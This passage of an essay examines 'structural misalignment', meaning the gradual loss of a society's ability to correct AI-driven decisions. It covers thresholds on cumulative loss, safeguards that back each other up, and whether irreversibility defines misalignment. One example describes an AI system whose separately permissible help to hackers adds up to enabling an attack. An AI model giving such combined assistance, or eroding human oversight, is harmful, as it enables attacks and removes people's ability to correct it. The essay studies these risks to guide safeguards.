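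Sahoo expects institutions to lose their human expertise in this way, with people defending each step as reasonable in the circumstances. In his model, formal ways to challenge AI decisions and minimum levels of attention for important problems delay the point of no return from about 15–20 years to 25–35, but don't prevent it. The dates are only illustrative, but the pattern is plausible, because a safeguard that slows each step without limiting the total will only postpone the result.

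The obvious remedy is to keep a running total from a fixed starting point and refuse any reform that would take it above 0.5. If the total were reset every year, a ministry could lose nearly half its remaining ability each year. But a running total may be unfair, because the seventh reform fails even though it is no more harmful than the first and may be the most useful. Ministries would also have a reason to rush their reforms through before others used up the allowance. To reduce this problem, the government could let a ministry regain some of the allowance by repairing earlier damage, for instance by training new auditors.

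Adding up separate scores can also underestimate the loss when safeguards back each other up. Suppose a ministry lets its experienced officials go. That alone would score 0.2, because claimants can still appeal to a tribunal. Closing the tribunal alone would also score 0.2, because experienced officials would still catch mistakes. If both go, nobody is left to correct a wrong decision, and the true loss might be 0.8 rather than 0.4. Großmann describes a similar case in which an AI system explains unfamiliar software to a group of hackers, interprets its logs and adapts existing code for them. Each of these may be permissible, but together they could make possible an attack that the group would otherwise have abandoned.

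Nobody will foresee all such combinations, which is a reason to follow Ciriacy-Wantrup and leave a margin. If people think the ability to correct mistakes might collapse at a total loss of 0.5, they should stop well before that. Sahoo proposes protecting some safeguards outright, by giving long-term institutions budgets that only a supermajority can change and by reserving some important decisions for people even when AI systems would be faster. He accepts that this is inefficient but considers it necessary to keep people able to govern.

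### Filters that measure the same thing

The four filters also overlap. A ministry can't correct its claims system partly because rehiring and retraining officials would be expensive. That expense raises delegation's score for correction as well as for cost, so a weighted sum partly counts it twice. If we drop the cost filter to avoid this and average the other three, delegation scores 0.43 and the language 0.30. The tie in the original example therefore depended on treating reversal cost as a separate loss.

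For the language, cost overlaps with value instead. Both scores would fall if people decided that the national language was a good enough substitute. Endorsement and value are related too, since people usually accept a future because they see something worthwhile in it.

Using the correction score as a gate makes double counting less of a problem, because people don't add the score to anything. A change that fails the gate is never weighed, so its reversal cost counts at most once. If a change passes, people can leave out of the weighing any part of the reversal cost they already considered at the gate.

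People need some ability to correct mistakes in order to use the other filters well. They discover which futures are worth having through research and argument, and they can't gauge public support for a future if nobody can publish an honest survey. Losing some of that ability therefore makes the scores on the other filters less reliable. This supports putting correction ability first. It also means that a society should be suspicious of low scores for value and endorsement if its press or universities have recently lost their independence.

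### A definition or a judgement of policy?

The irreversibility criterion was supposed to say what structural misalignment is. After all these additions, "misaligned" may just mean "worse on balance".

The weighing stage is the best reason to think so. Imagine two countries that lose the same language in the same way. Parents in the first gain much better schools and jobs by switching to the national language, while parents in the second gain almost nothing. Under weighing, the change may be acceptable in the first country and unacceptable in the second, although both lost the same option. The result depends on how good the policy was overall, and a cost-benefit analyst could have reached it without mentioning alignment.

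Großmann illustrates the danger of judging alignment by results with an imagined AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People might reasonably have called the system aligned at the time. If Transformers later did severe harm to society, a standard based only on results would reclassify the system as misaligned. Weighing has the same weakness, because the benefits of a social change may take decades to appear, and the society's diagnosis would keep changing as they emerged.

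The case for still calling it a definition depends on the gate. Whether people can notice a mistake, decide to change course and do so in time is a fact about a society at a particular date, even if it is hard to measure and the threshold is a matter of judgement. Doctors disagree about where high blood pressure begins, but diagnosing it is still different from recommending treatment. With the gate alone, a bad policy, such as a wasteful tax that voters can repeal, need not be a sign of misalignment. A policy can also be justified even though it makes misalignment worse. For example, a government at war might have to hand some decisions to AI systems that nobody can check. It would be more honest to call this a dangerous loss worth accepting than to deny that anything was lost.

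However, the gate doesn't quite match the original idea of structural misalignment, a course that people would not choose and that no single system has as its goal. The permanent constitution fails the gate, even though its people chose it and the AI systems' goal is to enforce it. The dying language passes, but it may fit the idea better, since nobody set out to kill it and its speakers might never have chosen to lose it. A defender could reasonably reply that the people who matter for the constitution are the later generations who had no choice, but that doesn't address the language.

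Großmann probably wouldn't mind an unclear boundary between definition and policy. He favours a definition by McKinlay and colleagues that treats value alignment as a continuing process, in which people and AI systems put values into practice while balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. Under that definition, judging policy is part of alignment. He also notes a difficulty with proposals to align AI with whatever principles a fair process produces, which is that people have to define a fair process instead of finding the right values. Similarly, people who use the gate don't have to agree on where their society should go, but they do have to agree on who must be able to change its direction and how much of that ability they can accept losing.
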